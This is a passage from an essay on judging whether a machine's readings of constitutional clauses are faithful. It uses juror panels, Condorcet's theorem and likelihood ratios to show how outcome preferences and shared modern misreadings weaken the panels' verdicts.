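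The share of votes still contains information that is lost if only the majority verdict is used. Officials who know that *a* is 0.9 should expect about 84 endorsements from 100 panellists if the ruling is faithful and about 64 if it is not. A result of 80 endorsements is about 250 times more probable if the ruling is faithful, while a result of 70 is about 200 times more probable if it is unfaithful. An endorsement by 70 per cent of the panel would therefore be strong evidence against the ruling's fidelity, even though most panellists found it faithful.

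These large ratios depend on knowing *a*, which is why the separate record of preferences matters. If *a* is 0.7, a faithful ruling should get about 72 endorsements and an unfaithful one about 52, so 70 would be evidence of fidelity after all.

Matched groups offer a way round this. Suppose one group sees the machine's reading produce a result that 90 per cent of its members like, and the other sees the same reading produce a result that only 10 per cent like. If the reading is faithful, 84 per cent of the first group and 36 per cent of the second endorse it, an average of 60. If it is unfaithful, 64 and 16 per cent do, an average of 40. The preferences cancel out, and the average of a large enough panel falls on the correct side of one-half. The difference between the groups, 48 points in both cases, measures how much approval of the result affects the votes. The preferences cancel exactly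 only if they are mirror images, which officials could check by asking separate groups how they feel about each result.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

Condorcet's theorem also requires independent votes. Panellists who learned the same modern sense of "dollars" will not make independent mistakes when they read the jury clause, even if officials keep them apart.

We can see what this does by setting *w* to 0, which leaves approval out of the model. Suppose that in a fraction *d* = 0.2 of cases, all the panellists share a modern misreading that makes the ruling look faithful, whether or not it is. In the rest, they read independently and each is right three times in four.

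Because of the shared misreading, a panel of any size will endorse at least 20 per cent of unfaithful rulings. It can endorse at most 100 per cent of faithful ones, so the likelihood ratio of a "faithful" majority cannot exceed 1/0.2, or 5. In general the limit is 1/*d*, where *d* is the minimum share of unfaithful rulings that the panel will endorse.

| Panellists | Ratio for a "faithful" majority, no shared error | Ratio with *d* = 0.2 |
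|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| 11 | 28 | 4.3 |
| 101 | more than 1 million | 5.0 |

If officials thought beforehand that the ruling was as likely to be faithful as not, a ratio of 5 would raise the probability to 83 per cent. That is useful, but far from the near-certainty that 101 independent readers would seem to justify. A second panel from the same population would not help, because its members would have learned the same modern sense.

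Reducing the shared error is better than enlarging the panel. If *d* falls to 0.1, a majority on a panel of only eleven has a ratio of about 7.4, which no panel can reach when *d* is 0.2. Asking panellists about the clause before showing them the ruling removes errors that come from the machine's explanation, but not errors they brought with them. To correct those, they would need evidence of how people used the words at adoption.

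In this model, unanimity can be worse evidence than a divided vote. If all twelve members of a panel endorse a ruling, the most likely explanation is the shared misreading, and the ratio is only about 1.1. If nine endorse it and three object, the model rules out the shared misreading, which would have affected everyone, and the ratio is 729. Nobody should take 729 literally, because a real misreading might well affect nine people and miss three who happened to know some history. A panel can also be unanimous because the clause is easy, and a twelve-to-none vote against a third senator would be credible. But when everyone agrees about a difficult clause, officials should check whether the agreement has a common cause before they rely on it.

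The limit of 5 does not apply to a majority against the ruling, because the misreading in this example only favours the ruling. A "not faithful" majority of eleven has a ratio of 28. With another ruling, a misreading might count against the ruling, as the modern sense of "dollars" does when the machine refuses a jury for 25 dollars. Officials would have to know about the misreading to tell which verdicts it weakens, and if they knew about it, they could correct it.

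When they don't know, their best protection is evidence from people or texts that are unlikely to share the panel's mistakes. Suppose a historian of the period endorses four-fifths of faithful rulings and one-fifth of unfaithful ones, and his errors are independent of the panel's. His endorsement has a ratio of 4. Multiplied by the large panel's ratio of 5, it gives 20, which would raise an even chance that a ruling is faithful to about 95 per cent. If he, like the panel, has read an old word in its modern sense, as the *Harvard Law Review* note did with "dollars", the two ratios cannot be multiplied, and his agreement adds much less.
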